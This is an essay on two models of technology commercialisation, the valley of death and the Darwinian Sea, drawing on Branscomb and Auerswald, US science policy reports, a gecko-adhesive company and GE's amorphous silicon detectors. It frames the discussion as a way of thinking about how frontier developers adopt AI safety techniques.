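# The valley of death and the Darwinian Sea: two models of how research reaches use, applied to AI safety techniques

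## What has to happen between an invention and a product?

The valley of death and the Darwinian Sea are two models of what happens to a new technology between the laboratory and the market. In the valley-of-death model, promising projects fail partway because money is scarcer there than before or after. In the Darwinian Sea model, many ideas, firms and funders compete during this interval, and only the adaptable survive. Both models came from debates over US technology policy, but the problem is general, since researchers produce more workable ideas than anyone ends up using. AI safety research is a recent example. Academics publish many methods for making AI models less likely to cause harm, but the companies that build the leading models adopt only some of them.

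Much of the vocabulary comes from *Between Invention and Innovation* (Branscomb and Auerswald, 2002), a study of who in the United States pays for the work that turns scientific ideas into products. Lewis Branscomb, a physicist and former chief scientist of IBM, and Philip Auerswald, an economist, drew a good part of their evidence from workshops in 2001 with investors, entrepreneurs and corporate research managers.

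Branscomb and Auerswald define an invention as a commercially promising idea for a product or service that is based on new science or technology and that its owner can protect, though not necessarily with a patent. At this point it is only knowledge, like a recipe. An innovation is the successful entry of a product made from that recipe into a particular market. A device that works on the bench but never finds a buyer is therefore only an invention. Early-stage technology development is the technical and business work between the two, which turns the idea into a product specification and a business case that investors can judge. Branscomb and Auerswald follow the project rather than the firm through this work because one project may pass through several firms, and they add that a project "does not exist unless it has a champion".

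### The five stages

Their model divides the whole path into five stages.

| Stage | What has to exist by the end | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic research | An explanation that someone could build on | Government science agencies, corporate research laboratories |
| 2. Proof of concept | A working demonstration in the laboratory (the invention) | The same agencies and laboratories, first-phase small-business research grants |
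| 3. Early-stage technology development | A specification, a production process with predictable costs, a business case | Angel investors, corporations, second-phase small-business research grants |
| 4. Product development | A product on the market (the innovation) | Venture capital |
| 5. Production and marketing | A business that earns returns | Corporate venture funds, share sales, commercial debt |

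Stage 3 runs from one technical milestone, proof of principle, to another, reduction to practice. A team has proof of principle when it can show, in a research setting, that a model of the product does what an identifiable group of buyers would want if it were cheap and reliable enough. The team then knows that the product can work. It reaches reduction to practice when it has a working model that meets a fixed specification, is made by processes similar to those of full-scale production, and allows enough variation that a factory could steadily turn out good units. The team can then promise an investor a cost and a delivery date.

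### One product through all five stages

An adhesive that copies the feet of geckos went through every stage, and its makers and funders left a fairly full record.

The basic research was on how geckos stick to surfaces, a question people had wondered about since at least Aristotle. A gecko's toes carry millions of microscopic hairs, each ending in hundreds of still finer tips. Cutkosky (2015), in *Climbing with adhesion*, explains that researchers could not properly answer the question until they had scanning electron microscopes and force sensors delicate enough to measure the pull of the hairs. Autumn, Sitti and colleagues (2002), in *Evidence for van der Waals adhesion in gecko setae*, gave the first direct experimental evidence that the hairs hold on by van der Waals forces, which are weak attractions between molecules that are almost touching. Public money paid for much of this work.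 Scientific American reported that the gecko research at Berkeley had received $2 million over a decade from government bodies, including the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA.

Proof of principle came in the form of very small samples. In 2003 scientists at the University of Manchester made a prototype adhesive about one square centimetre in size. Metin Sitti, one of the co-authors of the 2002 paper, had meanwhile moved to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he designed synthetic gecko hairs and patented them. According to Carnegie Mellon University, he formed a company, nanoGriptech, in 2009 to exploit the patents. (The company itself gives 2012 as the year of its incorporation.)

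The company's next problem was manufacturing. According to nanoGriptech's report to the NSF on its first small-business grant, reproduced in the grant database Grantome, laboratories were making the fibres by lithography, the chip industry's patterning method. The method was expensive, could take several days to make one small sample, and yielded pieces of several square centimetres. With the grant, the company built and tested a prototype machine that made the material continuously, at a fraction of the time and cost. *Catalyzing Commercialization*, an article that the NSF prepared with a magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes the process. The company makes a master template once, in a clean room, then copies it many times outside the clean room on slightly modified laminating equipment. Because the physics had not changed, this is a nearly pure example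 of reduction to practice.

Product development took longer. *Spinoff Releases Gecko-Inspired Adhesive* (Stokes, 2015) reported the launch of the material under the name Setex, with customers including NASA, the Department of Defense and some Fortune 500 companies. Larger industrial orders were harder to win. Nicholas Kuhn, the chief executive, told Lux in *ND Founders Profile #78* that buyers in the car and semiconductor industries want proof that a supplier can manufacture at scale, as well as proof that the material works. In March 2020 nanoGriptech (2020) announced $6 million of new investment, part of it to replace batch and sheet production with a high-throughput roll process. The company had already shown continuous manufacture on a prototype machine, but running it as a factory took further work and separate funding.

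The product that finally sold in volume was a consumer product, anti-slip nose pads for glasses. The engineers had noticed how well their prototypes gripped skin, and the company began selling the pads on Amazon in January 2020. The firm, now called Setex Technologies, claims that it took 45% of that market on Amazon's US site within 18 months, while Kuhn gave Lux a figure of 30%. Both numbers come from the seller, but even the lower one would count as successful entry into a particular market. Branscomb and Auerswald allow up to a decade between invention and innovation. Counting from 2009, nanoGriptech took six years if the 2015 launch marks the innovation, and eleven if the nose pads do.

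### Who pays

Angel investors are wealthy individuals, often with experience running their own companies, who put their own money into very young firms. The name comes from the backers of Broadway shows. Angels like to stay close to the firms they fund, and Jeff Sohl, who studies them at the University of New Hampshire, estimated that 95% of an angel's deals are within half a day's travel.

Venture capital firms invest money from pension funds, endowments and similar sources in young companies, and aim to sell their stakes at a profit. Branscomb and Auerswald stress that this makes them financial businesses, not research funders. Most firms prefer companies that have already finished stage 3.

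Corporate research, which large companies do in their own laboratories, is much larger in total than the other sources, but most of it goes into improving what the company already sells. Bruce Griffing of General Electric told one of the workshops that most development at a company like his was evolutionary and carried little technical risk. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, which interviewed corporate research managers for the study, estimated that early-stage work made up 13% of research spending in biopharmaceuticals and essentially none in computer software.

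The Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) requires large US government agencies to reserve part of their research budgets for small firms. Congress created it in 1982, and the reserved share is now 3.2% for any agency that spends $100 million or more a year on outside research. Agencies committed $4.4 billion to SBIR awards in the 2022 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). The programme's authority lapsed for six months before an April 2026 law renewed it to 2031. The law also lets the larger agencies award up to $30 million to a firm that has already had a second-phase grant, if the firm matches the award with new private capital or other federal funds.

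It is hard to say how much each source contributes to stage 3 because nobody has to report it. Branscomb and Auerswald made two estimates for 1998, one using a strict definition of early-stage work and the other a generous one. The totals differ more than sixfold, but the shares differ much less. Corporations account for 32 to 47%, angels for 24 to 28%, the federal government for 21 to 25% and venture capital for only 2 to 8%. These figures rest on heavy extrapolation, so the finding that venture capital has a small share is safer than any single percentage. The angels' share may also be slightly too high. Hans Severiens, who started a Silicon Valley group called the Band of Angels, told the Palo Alto workshop that its members expect a great return soon and are not very active in the gap before a business case exists.

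nanoGriptech's own funding followed the table fairly well. It lived at first on about $5 million of SBIR awards, which Kuhn called the lifeblood of many start-ups but also erratic. Half of the 2020 round then came from Inventram, a corporate venture firm.

### The linear model and its critics

Listed in order, the five stages resemble the older linear model of innovation, in which scientists make a discovery, applied researchers work out how to turn it into a technology, and engineers in private companies develop the product. The model fit an assumption in US policy that a country leading in basic science and military research would automatically gain the economic benefits. That assumption lost support in the 1980s, when Japanese firms overtook American ones in several high-tech industries and leading US companies failed to commercialise inventions from their own laboratories.

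Branscomb and Auerswald drew the path from invention to product as an idealised sequence of stages. Most of the managers and investors whom Booz Allen Hamilton interviewed accepted the stages but objected to the sequence, because their own projects had run in several parallel streams, looped back to earlier stages, and depended on developments outside any single company. The diagram placed patents near the start, but Mark Myers, formerly of Xerox, said they "occur throughout". Colin Blaydon of Dartmouth College said the diagram left out the many ways in which a project can branch off or end up somewhere else.

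The history of the gecko adhesive supports them. By the launch in 2015, six years after the company's founding, Carnegie Mellon held four patents and had eight more pending. Engineering work also contributed to basic research. While building a climbing robot with a similar adhesive, Cutkosky and other engineers worked out that a climber should pull harder with its front feet, because this kind of adhesive grips more strongly the harder it is pulled along the wall. This gave biologists a hypothesis about geckos, which force measurements on live animals supported.

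Other products fit the sequence even less well. The National Research Council's *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014) recounts the history of Gorilla Glass, the tough glass on most mobile phones. It began in 1953, when a faulty furnace at the glassmaker Corning overheated a sample, which then bounced instead of breaking. Corning had a strengthened glass to sell by 1961, but found no consistent market for it and shelved it in 1971. Demand came in 2007 with the smartphone, and Corning's scientists had to reformulate the glass to make it thinner and clearer. Corning did all the research itself and could already manufacture the material, but the material lacked a use.

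Many products do not start from new science. Issues in Science and Technology's *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* examined 143 start-ups worth a billion dollars or more and found that only eight cited more than ten scientific papers in their patents. Most of the rest sold internet services that became feasible as chips, screens and connections got cheaper. Patent citations are a rough measure, since internet firms patent little, and the article acknowledges that the cheaper chips depended on science. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that new products usually begin in a university laboratory.

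The stages still describe the jobs that have to be done, but not the order in which they happen. Someone had to learn how geckos stick, make a sample, find a cheap manufacturing process and find a buyer, even though the work moved back and forth between these jobs and the buyers turned out to be people who wear glasses.

### Where AI safety techniques fit

A frontier developer is a company that trains and deploys AI models among the most capable of their time, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. A safety technique is a method for making an AI model less likely to cause harm, or for detecting when it might. Adoption means that a developer uses the technique to train, test or run a model it offers to users; a trial in a research paper does not count. Developers rarely sell a safety technique as a separate product. They build it into a model that customers pay for. A technique is therefore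 more like the fasteners nanoGriptech designed for car upholstery, which reach the public only if a carmaker puts them in a seat, than like the company's nose pads, which anyone can order.

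## What does the valley of death claim, and where did the image come from?

According to the valley-of-death model, projects stall for lack of money because they outgrow research grants before they qualify for investment. People now usually cite the model to argue for public funding, but its early users drew more varied conclusions, and the congressional committee that made the phrase famous advised against direct federal funding.

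### Environmental technology in the 1990s

The phrase was in use by December 1994, the date of the U.S. Small Business Administration's *Bridging The Valley of Death*. This study for the Environmental Protection Agency was about why small American firms were not doing better in pollution prevention and cleanup technology. The study team held round tables in three cities, visited firms and canvassed twenty lenders. They wrote of firms in the "valley of death" stage as if readers would recognise the term, so it is probably older than the study.

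In their account, a firm needs more capital at almost every stage of development, but the supply does not rise to match. At first the developer relies on unpaid work, savings, small investments from relatives, and research grants. These usually run out before there is a final model. Demonstrating the technology comes next and costs much more. Few government programmes pay for demonstrations, and venture capitalists and customers want to see one before they commit. Firms that cannot afford this step disappear or sell out to foreign investors, and either way the United States loses the benefit of research it paid for.

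But the study team did not think money was the root of the problem. Regulators in 200 to 300 regional and local districts issued permits site by site, so a firm that had proved its method in one place had to prove it again in the next. A proposed regulation might change after a firm had built a product to meet it. Venture capitalists said they turned down environmental firms mainly because the firms lacked seasoned managers. The team therefore thought investors were behaving as one would expect, and warned that no financial remedy would work while the regulatory problems lasted. It proposed a privately managed investment company, the Envirobank, which would have government backing but would have to make a profit. It did not recommend a new grant programme, partly because there was no budget for one.

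Other writers soon took up the phrase. Ford, Koutsky and Spiwak (2007), in *A Valley of Death in the Innovation Sequence*, quote a definition that Clyde Frank and colleagues published in the *Journal of Technology Transfer* in 1996. Frank's group places a technology in the valley when it cannot get from its demonstration phase through commercialisation. Branscomb and Auerswald recount that Mary Good, a former Undersecretary of Commerce for Technology, described much the same problem as an "innovation gap". She blamed it on global competition, which she said pushed American firms towards short-term improvements.

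### The 1998 House report

The phrase "valley of death" became established in science policy through *Unlocking Our Future*, a report by the Science Committee of the US House of Representatives. Newt Gingrich, then Speaker, had asked the committee for a long-range science and technology policy. Vernon Ehlers, the first research physicist elected to Congress, led the work. The committee released the report on 24 September 1998, and the full House approved it two weeks later.

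The valley appears in the chapter on industry, *The Private Sector's Role in the Scientific Enterprise*. The committee worried about what Charles Vest, the president of MIT, called "mid-level" research, which turns basic findings into an emerging technology and then into a product. Federal money was limited, so the government had to concentrate on basic research. Companies faced global competition and shareholders who wanted quick returns, so they were moving their research closer to the market. The committee wrote that the gap between federally funded basic research and industry's research had always existed but was "becoming wider and deeper". Rodriguez (1999), speaking for Ehlers's office in *Unlocking Our Future*, described the gap as a netherworld where discoveries of great benefit to society might be "lost or forgotten".

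What people often forget is that the committee did not want the government to pay for crossing the valley. It held that mid-level research belongs in companies, because the company that does the work owns the results and should therefore also bear the risk of failure. The remedies it preferred were mostly indirect:

- tax policies that encourage people to invest in young technology companies
- a permanent tax credit for research, which Congress was then renewing a year at a time even though projects could last much longer
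- partnerships between universities, companies and state governments
- patent protection, and online databases of federally funded research.

The committee thought that many of the best partnerships were informal, with people moving between universities and companies. Lewis Branscomb, who later proposed the Darwinian Sea as a better image than the valley, testified that the most powerful way to spread knowledge was for young scientists, engineers and doctors to take it with them into commercial jobs.

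The committee opposed direct funding for three reasons. Other countries had tried to help particular technologies to market, usually without success, and the committee thought "the market is the best selector of new technologies". It also feared that money spent on the valley would come out of basic research, which no one else could fund in the government's place. Finally, it argued that the valley was too large for federal money alone to bridge "in any significant way".

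However, the same chapter describes a large pool of private money available for promising young technology firms. If that is right, the problem is less a lack of money than investors' unwillingness to put it into this kind of work. The proposed tax changes would then make sense, because they would make such investments more attractive. But most people take "valley of death" to mean a lack of money, and the committee did not explain the difference.

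In *The Ehlers Report*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 1999, Kevin Finneran complained that the committee's only recommendation on commercial innovation was the permanent tax credit. This was a little unfair, because the list included other recommendations, though the tax credit was the most concrete. Finneran also thought the committee was still reasoning within an old framework, and cited the linear model as an example of how long such ideas persist. The valley image depends partly on that model, because a gap between basic research and product development is easiest to picture if the two lie at opposite ends of a line.

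The well-known drawing of the valley came later. Branscomb and Auerswald took it from an unpublished lecture that Ehlers gave in November 2000. The drawing shows the valley of death between two areas of high ground, labeled "Basic Research; Invention" and "Applied Research; Innovation". It has no numbers, and no label for what the height of the ground measures. Ford and colleagues, who called the drawing "boilerplate" in 2007, took the height to mean the availability of funding.

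### The case for the Advanced Technology Program

The Advanced Technology Program (ATP), established in 1988 within the Commerce Department, shared the cost of industrial research that was too risky or too far from the market to attract enough private investment. Recipients had to pay at least half of a project's cost, and funding ended after three years for a single company or five for a joint venture. By 2001 the programme had accepted 522 of 4,435 proposals.

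Democrats and Republicans also fought over ATP. The Clinton administration tripled its budget in 1993 and planned to raise it to $1.5 billion. Republicans took control of Congress in 1995 and tried to abolish the program. It then received about $200 million a year until the George W. Bush administration proposed to suspend its funding. Opponents called it corporate welfare. In *ATP and the Valley of Death*, Hand also reported complaints that it had paid for duplicate research.

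Supporters needed to argue that the programme did something the market would not, and they used the image of the valley to do so. In *Repositioning the Advanced Technology Program*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2001, Glenn Fong wrote that helping to bridge the valley was a core rationale for ATP. He praised the House report's description of the gap but left out its advice against filling the gap with federal money.

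Fong supported ATP but had reservations. He noticed that it measured its success by things like faster commercialisation, pilot production and early sales. This suggested that much of its money went to work close to ordinary product development, where it might be displacing private funds. He wanted the programme to move back towards longer-range research, and to let universities and national laboratories receive awards directly.

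Four years later, Charles Wessner, who ran a programme on innovation at the National Academies, went further when he urged a Senate subcommittee to keep funding ATP. In *An Assessment of Federal Funding for Private Research and Development* (Wessner, 2005), he credited Ehlers with the image of the valley and showed the senators his own version of the diagram, with federally funded research, product development, and the words "No Capital". He called it a myth that "if it is a good idea, the market will fund it", arguing that investors know less about a new technology than its inventor does and so hesitate to pay for the demonstration that would convince them.

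Wessner was thus using Ehlers's image to argue for a policy that Ehlers's committee had rejected. He could do this because the image shows a gap but leaves open who should fill it, and with what. Interested agencies also funded research on the valley. ATP itself funded Branscomb and Auerswald's study, and the Commerce Department funded the one by Ford and colleagues. But both studies raised doubts about the standard account of the valley, so the funding does not seem to have determined their conclusions.

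### How a project gets stuck

At Branscomb and Auerswald's Palo Alto workshop in 2001, Gerald Adolph, a consultant at Booz Allen Hamilton, offered an explanation for why a good project might run out of money at one particular point. He said a project is in the valley when "the bill" has grown large enough for managers to ask what the team is doing and what they will get out of it, but it is too early for the team to answer. If the team has an answer by the time managers ask, it has already "scooted over" the valley.

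Suppose an engineer at a large company invents a promising coating. The first $50,000 comes from the laboratory's own budget, with few questions asked. The next step is a $2 million pilot production line, which needs approval from an executive who wants to know what the coating will cost per square metre and who will buy it. The engineer can't work out the cost without running the pilot line, and so can't get the money to build it, even though the company may have plenty.

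On this account, the valley's length depends on when the question is asked and when it can be answered. A patient funder can delay the question. A cheap test, or a manager experienced enough to estimate well, can bring the answer sooner. The small-business grants to nanoGriptech, the maker of the gecko adhesive, arguably did both, since they gave the company time and paid for its prototype machine.

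Adolph added that managers in this position worry about whether the technology will work, whether customers will value it, and also whether their own company will collect any of that value. He gave the example of a stain-resistant fibre. In carpets, only one company stands between the fibre maker and the shops, and carpet companies tend not to have strong brands, so the fibre maker can charge for its invention. In clothing, three to five parties may stand between the fibre maker and the person who cares about stains, and getting paid is much harder. A team developing the fibre for clothing could have a working product, a known cost and willing wearers, and still be unable to show its managers that the company would collect any of the value.

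### Four premises

Ford and colleagues describe the valley as a place where products with "welfare-enhancing potential perish for want of funding". If we add the high ground in Ehlers's drawing and the remedy that ATP's supporters drew from it, the model comes to four premises:

1. There are worthwhile projects in the middle of the path, meaning projects whose benefits would exceed the cost of finishing them.
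2. These projects stop for want of money.
3. Money is scarcer there, relative to what projects need, than it is before or after.
4. More money would carry the projects across.

The first premise is plausible but ambiguous, because a project can be worthwhile to the public without being worthwhile to an investor. The Small Business Administration made this point about environmental technology, where many of the people who benefit from cleaner air or water never pay the firm responsible. An investor may be right to turn down such a firm.

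The second premise is hard to check because most failures look from the inside like running out of money. A firm with no revenue closes when its cash is gone, whether the cause was a missing permit, poor management or a product that nobody wanted. Some people who talk about the valley do not think money is the main problem. The National Academies' *Transforming Research and Higher Education Institutions in the Next 75 Years* (2023) records a 2022 panel on the "valleys of death". Geraldine Richmond of the Department of Energy said that recent laws had added resources across the whole range of research and that "the funding is there". She wanted institutions to take more risks. Mark Fishman of Harvard blamed the difficulty of the science and the bureaucracies that separate universities, drug companies and hospitals. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, thought the limiting factor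 was leaders, not money or ideas. These are the impressions of three people from well-funded institutions, so they are weak evidence about start-ups that have run out of money. Still, they show that someone can believe the middle stage is difficult without accepting the second premise.

The third premise distinguishes a valley from a long slope. Ford and colleagues point out that the usual reasons companies spend too little on research, such as risk and the difficulty of keeping the profits, apply at least as strongly to basic research. A dip in the middle therefore needs further explanation. The premise also concerns money relative to need, so a valley could exist even if total spending rose from one stage to the next, as long as costs rose faster.

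The fourth premise matters most to anyone deciding whether to fund a project, and it does not follow from the other three. A project may lack a permit or a supplier as well as money, in which case funding would only change where it stops. A grant may also go to a project that a company would have funded anyway, which was Fong's worry about ATP. The House committee accepted that there was a gap but denied that federal money could close it.

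### Where is the valley?

Testing these claims requires knowing which stage to look at, and people who use the phrase disagree about that. Even Ehlers and Fong, supposedly describing the same gap, placed applied research differently. Ehlers put it on the far side of the valley, as something industry already funded, while Fong thought it was what was missing and put it at the bottom. Substantial corporate spending on applied research would therefore fit Ehlers's picture and count against Fong's.

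Others put the valley later. The Small Business Administration put it at the demonstration stage. For Branscomb and Auerswald, the critical gap is stage 3 of their model, between an invention and a validated business case, though they prefer another name for it. In defence, the National Research Council's *Accelerating Technology Transition* (2004) uses the phrase for the difficulty of putting "proven technologies" to use, so the valley starts after the technical doubts are largely over. A witness quoted on openparliament.ca, a site that publishes Canadian parliamentary debates, extended it to a company's first sales. The witness explained that an early customer may get what is really a prototype, and building it can cost three to a hundred times what the customer pays, so each sale adds to the company's losses. RMI's *Climate Tech's Four Valleys of Death* describes four valleys instead of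 one, the last of which comes when climate technologies need investors and underwriters who understand a new kind of infrastructure.

The Canadian witness was talking about one company's cash flow, while the House committee was talking about how a whole country divides its research spending. Almost every new product costs money before it earns any, so nearly every company has a valley in the witness's sense, including those whose investors are happy to cover the losses. Companies' losses on their first sales are therefore very weak evidence about whether the country spends too little on mid-level research.

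Official statistics do not help much either. The US government sorts research spending into basic research, applied research and development. Branscomb and Auerswald explain that "applied research" includes both original work that might lead to a new technology and the routine use of existing knowledge to solve practical problems, and that the data offer no way to separate the two. They concluded that it would be extremely difficult to show a funding gap in the economist's sense, meaning less funding than would be best for society. That would take reliable figures for the supply of early-stage money and the demand for it, and an estimate of how much the public would gain from a little more funding for each project. Their estimates of who paid for stage 3 therefore do not show whether the total was too small.

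## What does the Darwinian Sea claim instead?

Branscomb and Auerswald proposed the Darwinian Sea because they thought the valley of death gave a false picture of the interval between invention and innovation. Death Valley is barren, so the image suggests that a project dies because it has nothing to keep it alive. They instead described the interval as a sea between two stable shores, with science and technology on one side and business and finance on the other. The sea is full of technical and business ideas, "big fish and little fish contending", and the creative, agile and persistent survive. A project can still run out of money, but it can also lose to a rival or fail to find anyone who understands it.

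Projects also change on the way across. In *Where Do High Tech Commercial Innovations Come From?*, a lecture at Duke University, Branscomb (2004) described a loop in which refining a technology in pilot manufacturing changes what the product can do. The product may then suit a different market, so the team has to redesign it, and the new design needs a different manufacturing process. If Branscomb is right, nobody knows at the start exactly what the product will be, much as nanoGriptech did not set out to sell nose pads. The valley image, by contrast, suggests that the idea is already finished and only needs funding.

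### Three challenges

In earlier work on technical risk, Branscomb and his colleagues identified three challenges, one of which is the researcher's motivation. A scientist may be convinced that a discovery could become a product, but making it cheap, reliable and appealing enough to sell can take years of further research. Branscomb and Auerswald say that few academic scientists have an incentive to do this work, and that the agencies that fund them don't either. A larger grant would not necessarily help, because a professor whose incentives haven't changed would probably spend it on more of the research professors already do.

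Another challenge is mistrust between the technologist and the investor or manager. They have different training, sources of information and ways of talking. The technologist knows what is feasible and new, and risks a loss of reputation if the project fails. The investor knows how products reach markets, is usually risking other people's money, and would be just as happy to profit from another technology. The investor has to trust the technologist on much of the technical case, and the less they trust each other, the worse they communicate. Arden Bement, who later directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), told the Washington workshop that some companies are exceptions because their managers take part from the beginning. Branscomb's earlier work had suggested that medium-sized firms were especially likely to combine the two kinds of expertise.

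The remaining challenge is finance. Branscomb and Auerswald kept the valley of death, the shortage of money between research grants and investment, in their own model. They also wrote that markets do not allocate risk capital efficiently to early-stage ventures, and that entrepreneurs consistently report trouble raising sums between $200,000 and $2 million. So in both models inventors struggle to find money, but the models differ on why, and on whether money is the main thing missing.

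### How an information gap comes to look like a funding gap

Participants in the Washington and Palo Alto workshops broadly agreed that time, information and people were as scarce as cash. Information about projects' technical and market prospects was especially scarce, as were people able to check it. Jeff Sohl, who studies angel investors, said angels had told him they had capital but could not find enough good projects, though they could find "plenty of laundromats and dry cleaners". He concluded that the funding gap had become more of an information gap.

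Suppose ten inventors each ask an investor for $1 million. Two of the projects would return $4 million each and the other eight would return nothing. If the investor can't tell which projects are good, each million invested returns $800,000 on average, so the investor turns down all ten. Doubling the investor's fund wouldn't change this, because each investment would still lose money on average. But if an expert can identify the two good projects for $100,000 per project examined, the investor spends $1 million on the expert and $2 million on the two projects, and gets back $8 million.

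Without the expert, a rich investor refuses to fund the two inventors with good projects, even though their work would be profitable, and they reasonably call this a funding gap. A grant could help them if it paid for a prototype that showed which projects were good. Money can buy this information only if it pays for the right test and somebody can judge the result.

Auerswald and Branscomb (2003), in *Valleys of Death and Darwinian Seas*, explored the hypothesis that unequal information and motivation, together with gaps between institutions, systematically deter private investment. They drew on the economists Kenneth Arrow and Richard Zeckhauser. Zeckhauser had pointed out two problems that explaining a project better would not remove: an inventor may have to give away a technical secret before a buyer can value it, and buyers worry about overpaying because the seller knows more than they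 do.

Some evidence suggests that grants work partly by supplying information. Hylan Lyon of Marlow Industries, a maker of thermoelectric coolers, told the Palo Alto workshop that winning a series of competitive small-business grants had convinced his company's senior managers that his plans were credible. In a note printed with Watkins and Schlie (2006), in *Direct and Spillover Effects of ATP-Funded Photonics Technologies*, ATP's evaluation office reported a similar "halo effect" among outside investors. The office was evaluating its own program, so its report may be biased, but it is consistent with Lyon's account.

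The timing of the workshops weakens the case somewhat. They took place in early 2001, before venture investment fell sharply, and Branscomb and Auerswald acknowledge that this may have made information seem like the bigger problem. The scarcest resource probably changes with the investment cycle. After a boom, investors have plenty of cash but too few projects they trust, while in a slump even a well-understood project may go unfunded.

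### Complementary assets and value capture

A team can have money, a working product and an investor who understands it, and still be unable to sell the product because it lacks complementary assets. These are the things a new technology needs before anyone can use it, including suppliers, equipment, distribution, repair services and trained users. For example, a hydrogen car needs hydrogen stations, and a new operating system needs software. Gerald Adolph, the consultant who explained how projects get stuck in the valley, said that when he and his colleagues worked with clients on radical innovations, they spent most of their time worrying about this infrastructure.

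The shortage can start well before launch. BP Solar had to develop its own production equipment, which slowed its work and raised its costs. Richard Spitzer of Integrated Magnetoelectronics found that borrowing equipment took a lot of time and wasn't good enough for making working prototypes. More money would have helped in both cases, but it can't always make other companies work faster.

Watkins and Schlie studied two firms that were developing very small displays. Displaytech won a $1.75 million ATP award in 1994, while Uniax reached the last round of the same competition but did not win. Watkins and Schlie estimate that the award sped up Displaytech's technology by about two years. Yet both firms took longer than planned to commercialise, partly because other technologies that they or their customers needed had not advanced as expected. Displaytech also had not foreseen its main market,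 which was viewfinders for digital cameras and camcorders. In this case, funding sped up development but did not remove the dependence on other technologies, though one pair of firms can't establish a general rule.

Value capture is the share of a technology's benefits that its maker keeps as revenue. The chain of companies between maker and user affects this share. Adolph's example was a stain-resistant fibre that earns more in carpets than in clothing. Bement added that a firm entering a market also needs to control the technologies or patents that will keep it there once competitors respond. A company that expects rivals to collect the profits has a good reason not to invest, however useful the product would be.

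### Amorphous silicon at General Electric

General Electric (GE) had far more money than any start-up, so its work on amorphous silicon is a useful test of whether a lack of funding was the obstacle. Amorphous silicon lacks a crystal's regular structure. Manufacturers can spread it in thin films over large sheets of glass, which makes it suitable for flat displays and large light sensors.

Bruce Griffing of GE told the Washington workshop that the company passed over consumer displays because they were a commodity business that would not earn high margins. GE preferred aerospace because aircraft makers needed very high-performance displays in fairly small numbers, so it could build a less expensive factory. The technology was much the same in both markets, but GE could expect to capture more of its value in aerospace.

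The material was also used in digital X-ray detectors for medicine. In these, one layer turns X-rays into light and an amorphous silicon array underneath turns the light into electrical charges, which a computer assembles into a picture. Pelsoci (2003), in *Low-Cost Manufacturing Process Technology for Amorphous Silicon Detector Panels*, reports that GE's research centre began developing these detectors in 1990, and that the Pentagon's DARPA helped pay for early demonstrations. GE aimed first at heart imaging, where buyers would accept higher prices, and then moved on to mammography and chest X-rays with support from the Army, the Navy and the federal Office of Women's Health.

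GE nearly ended the project. The head of its medical systems business opposed continuing, so Griffing and his boss pleaded directly with Jack Welch, the chief executive. Griffing said he did not think they would have succeeded without their contracts from DARPA and the National Institutes of Health. The contracts made GE's own money go further, and Welch was also impressed that outsiders thought the work was worth paying for. Slides by GE Global Research list "cheerleader" and "evangelist" among the duties of Lonnie Edelheit, then head of research, and describe digital X-ray as a billion-dollar business.

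GE also needed a factory. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, GE transferred its research to EG&G, a company with more than ten years' experience in amorphous silicon. EG&G finished developing the technology and began building a plant. Robinson reported in the photonics trade press that GE's system would be the only medical use of the detector, while EG&G could sell it for other uses, such as industrial testing. GE thus gained a complementary asset, the factory, without giving up the medical market.

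GE's researchers later proposed a cheaper way to make the detectors, but the company hesitated again. Management doubted that the process would work, some executives saw little point in going beyond heart imaging, and the Clinton administration's healthcare reform plans had made demand uncertain. ATP agreed to pay $1.575 million of a $3.438 million project, which GE and its manufacturing partner finished in 2000. They cut production steps from about 300 to 200 and expected to reduce costs by 25%. Edelheit told Pelsoci that GE would have shelved the idea if ATP had turned it down.

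GE could easily have found $1.6 million, but its managers hadn't agreed that the project was worth the risk. The outside money mattered largely because it changed their minds. NIST's *Understanding Private-Sector Decision Making for Early-Stage Technology Development* (2005), which drew on 39 interviews with corporate executives and venture capitalists, concluded that this pattern is common. When a radical idea is meant for a market that a large firm already serves, the obstacles are more institutional than financial. For instance, the new product may not fit existing production lines, or may make a profitable older product obsolete.

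Most of this account comes from the project's champions, in studies that ATP paid for, and they had reason to stress how much the outside funding mattered. It is also a success story, and GE presumably rejected other proposals whose champions never got to see Welch. Some of those rejections may have been correct.

### What "Darwinian" can mean

Branscomb and Auerswald use "Darwinian" as a metaphor, but the word can also have a more exact meaning. An evolutionary process has three parts: variation (something exists in different versions), selection (some versions do better than others because of how they differ), and retention (something preserves the successful versions, so that they become more common or serve as the starting point for new ones).

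The best-known application to business is *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), by the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter. In their theory, companies mostly follow routines, which are established ways of making, pricing and researching things. Companies that are doing badly search for new routines, which creates variation. Companies with profitable routines expand while the others shrink, which is selection. Companies also tend to keep routines that have worked, which is retention.

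Suppose half of an industry's capacity uses a process that lets its owners expand by 10% a year, and the other half uses one that makes its owners shrink by 10% a year. After five years the better process accounts for about 73% of capacity, even though no company has switched and nobody had to work out which process was better.

At GE, the variants were the possible uses of amorphous silicon. Managers did most of the selecting, based on expected margins, factory costs and risk. GE retained what it learned from one kind of detector as patents and manufacturing knowledge, which it could reuse in the next. However, GE's researchers chose new uses deliberately, whereas mutations arise regardless of what an organism needs. Nelson and Winter accepted this difference and called their theory Lamarckian, because companies can pass on what they learn.

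Anyone using the model also needs to say what is supposed to survive, because a technology can outlive the company that developed it, and a company can survive by abandoning a technology. Branscomb and Auerswald mainly follow projects, but they also write of a struggle between institutions and ways of managing innovation.

Branscomb guessed that an idea has perhaps a one in ten chance of becoming an innovation, the resulting company a one in ten chance of growing large enough to go public or merge, and that company a one in ten chance of reaching the Fortune 500. This gives odds of one in a thousand, though he said there were no really good numbers. A high failure rate does not by itself show that selection is happening, because a shortage of money could produce the same odds. But if a shortage ends projects indiscriminately, the survivors should look much like the failures except for their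 access to funds. If selection is happening, they should also differ in things like cost, ease of manufacture and fit with what customers already own.

### Two objections

The Darwinian Sea is vulnerable to a complaint that critics often make about evolutionary explanations: if "fit" just means "survived", then "the fittest survive" is true whatever happens. It is easy to call founders agile and persistent after they have succeeded, but plenty of people whose projects fail were persistent too, and we call them stubborn instead.

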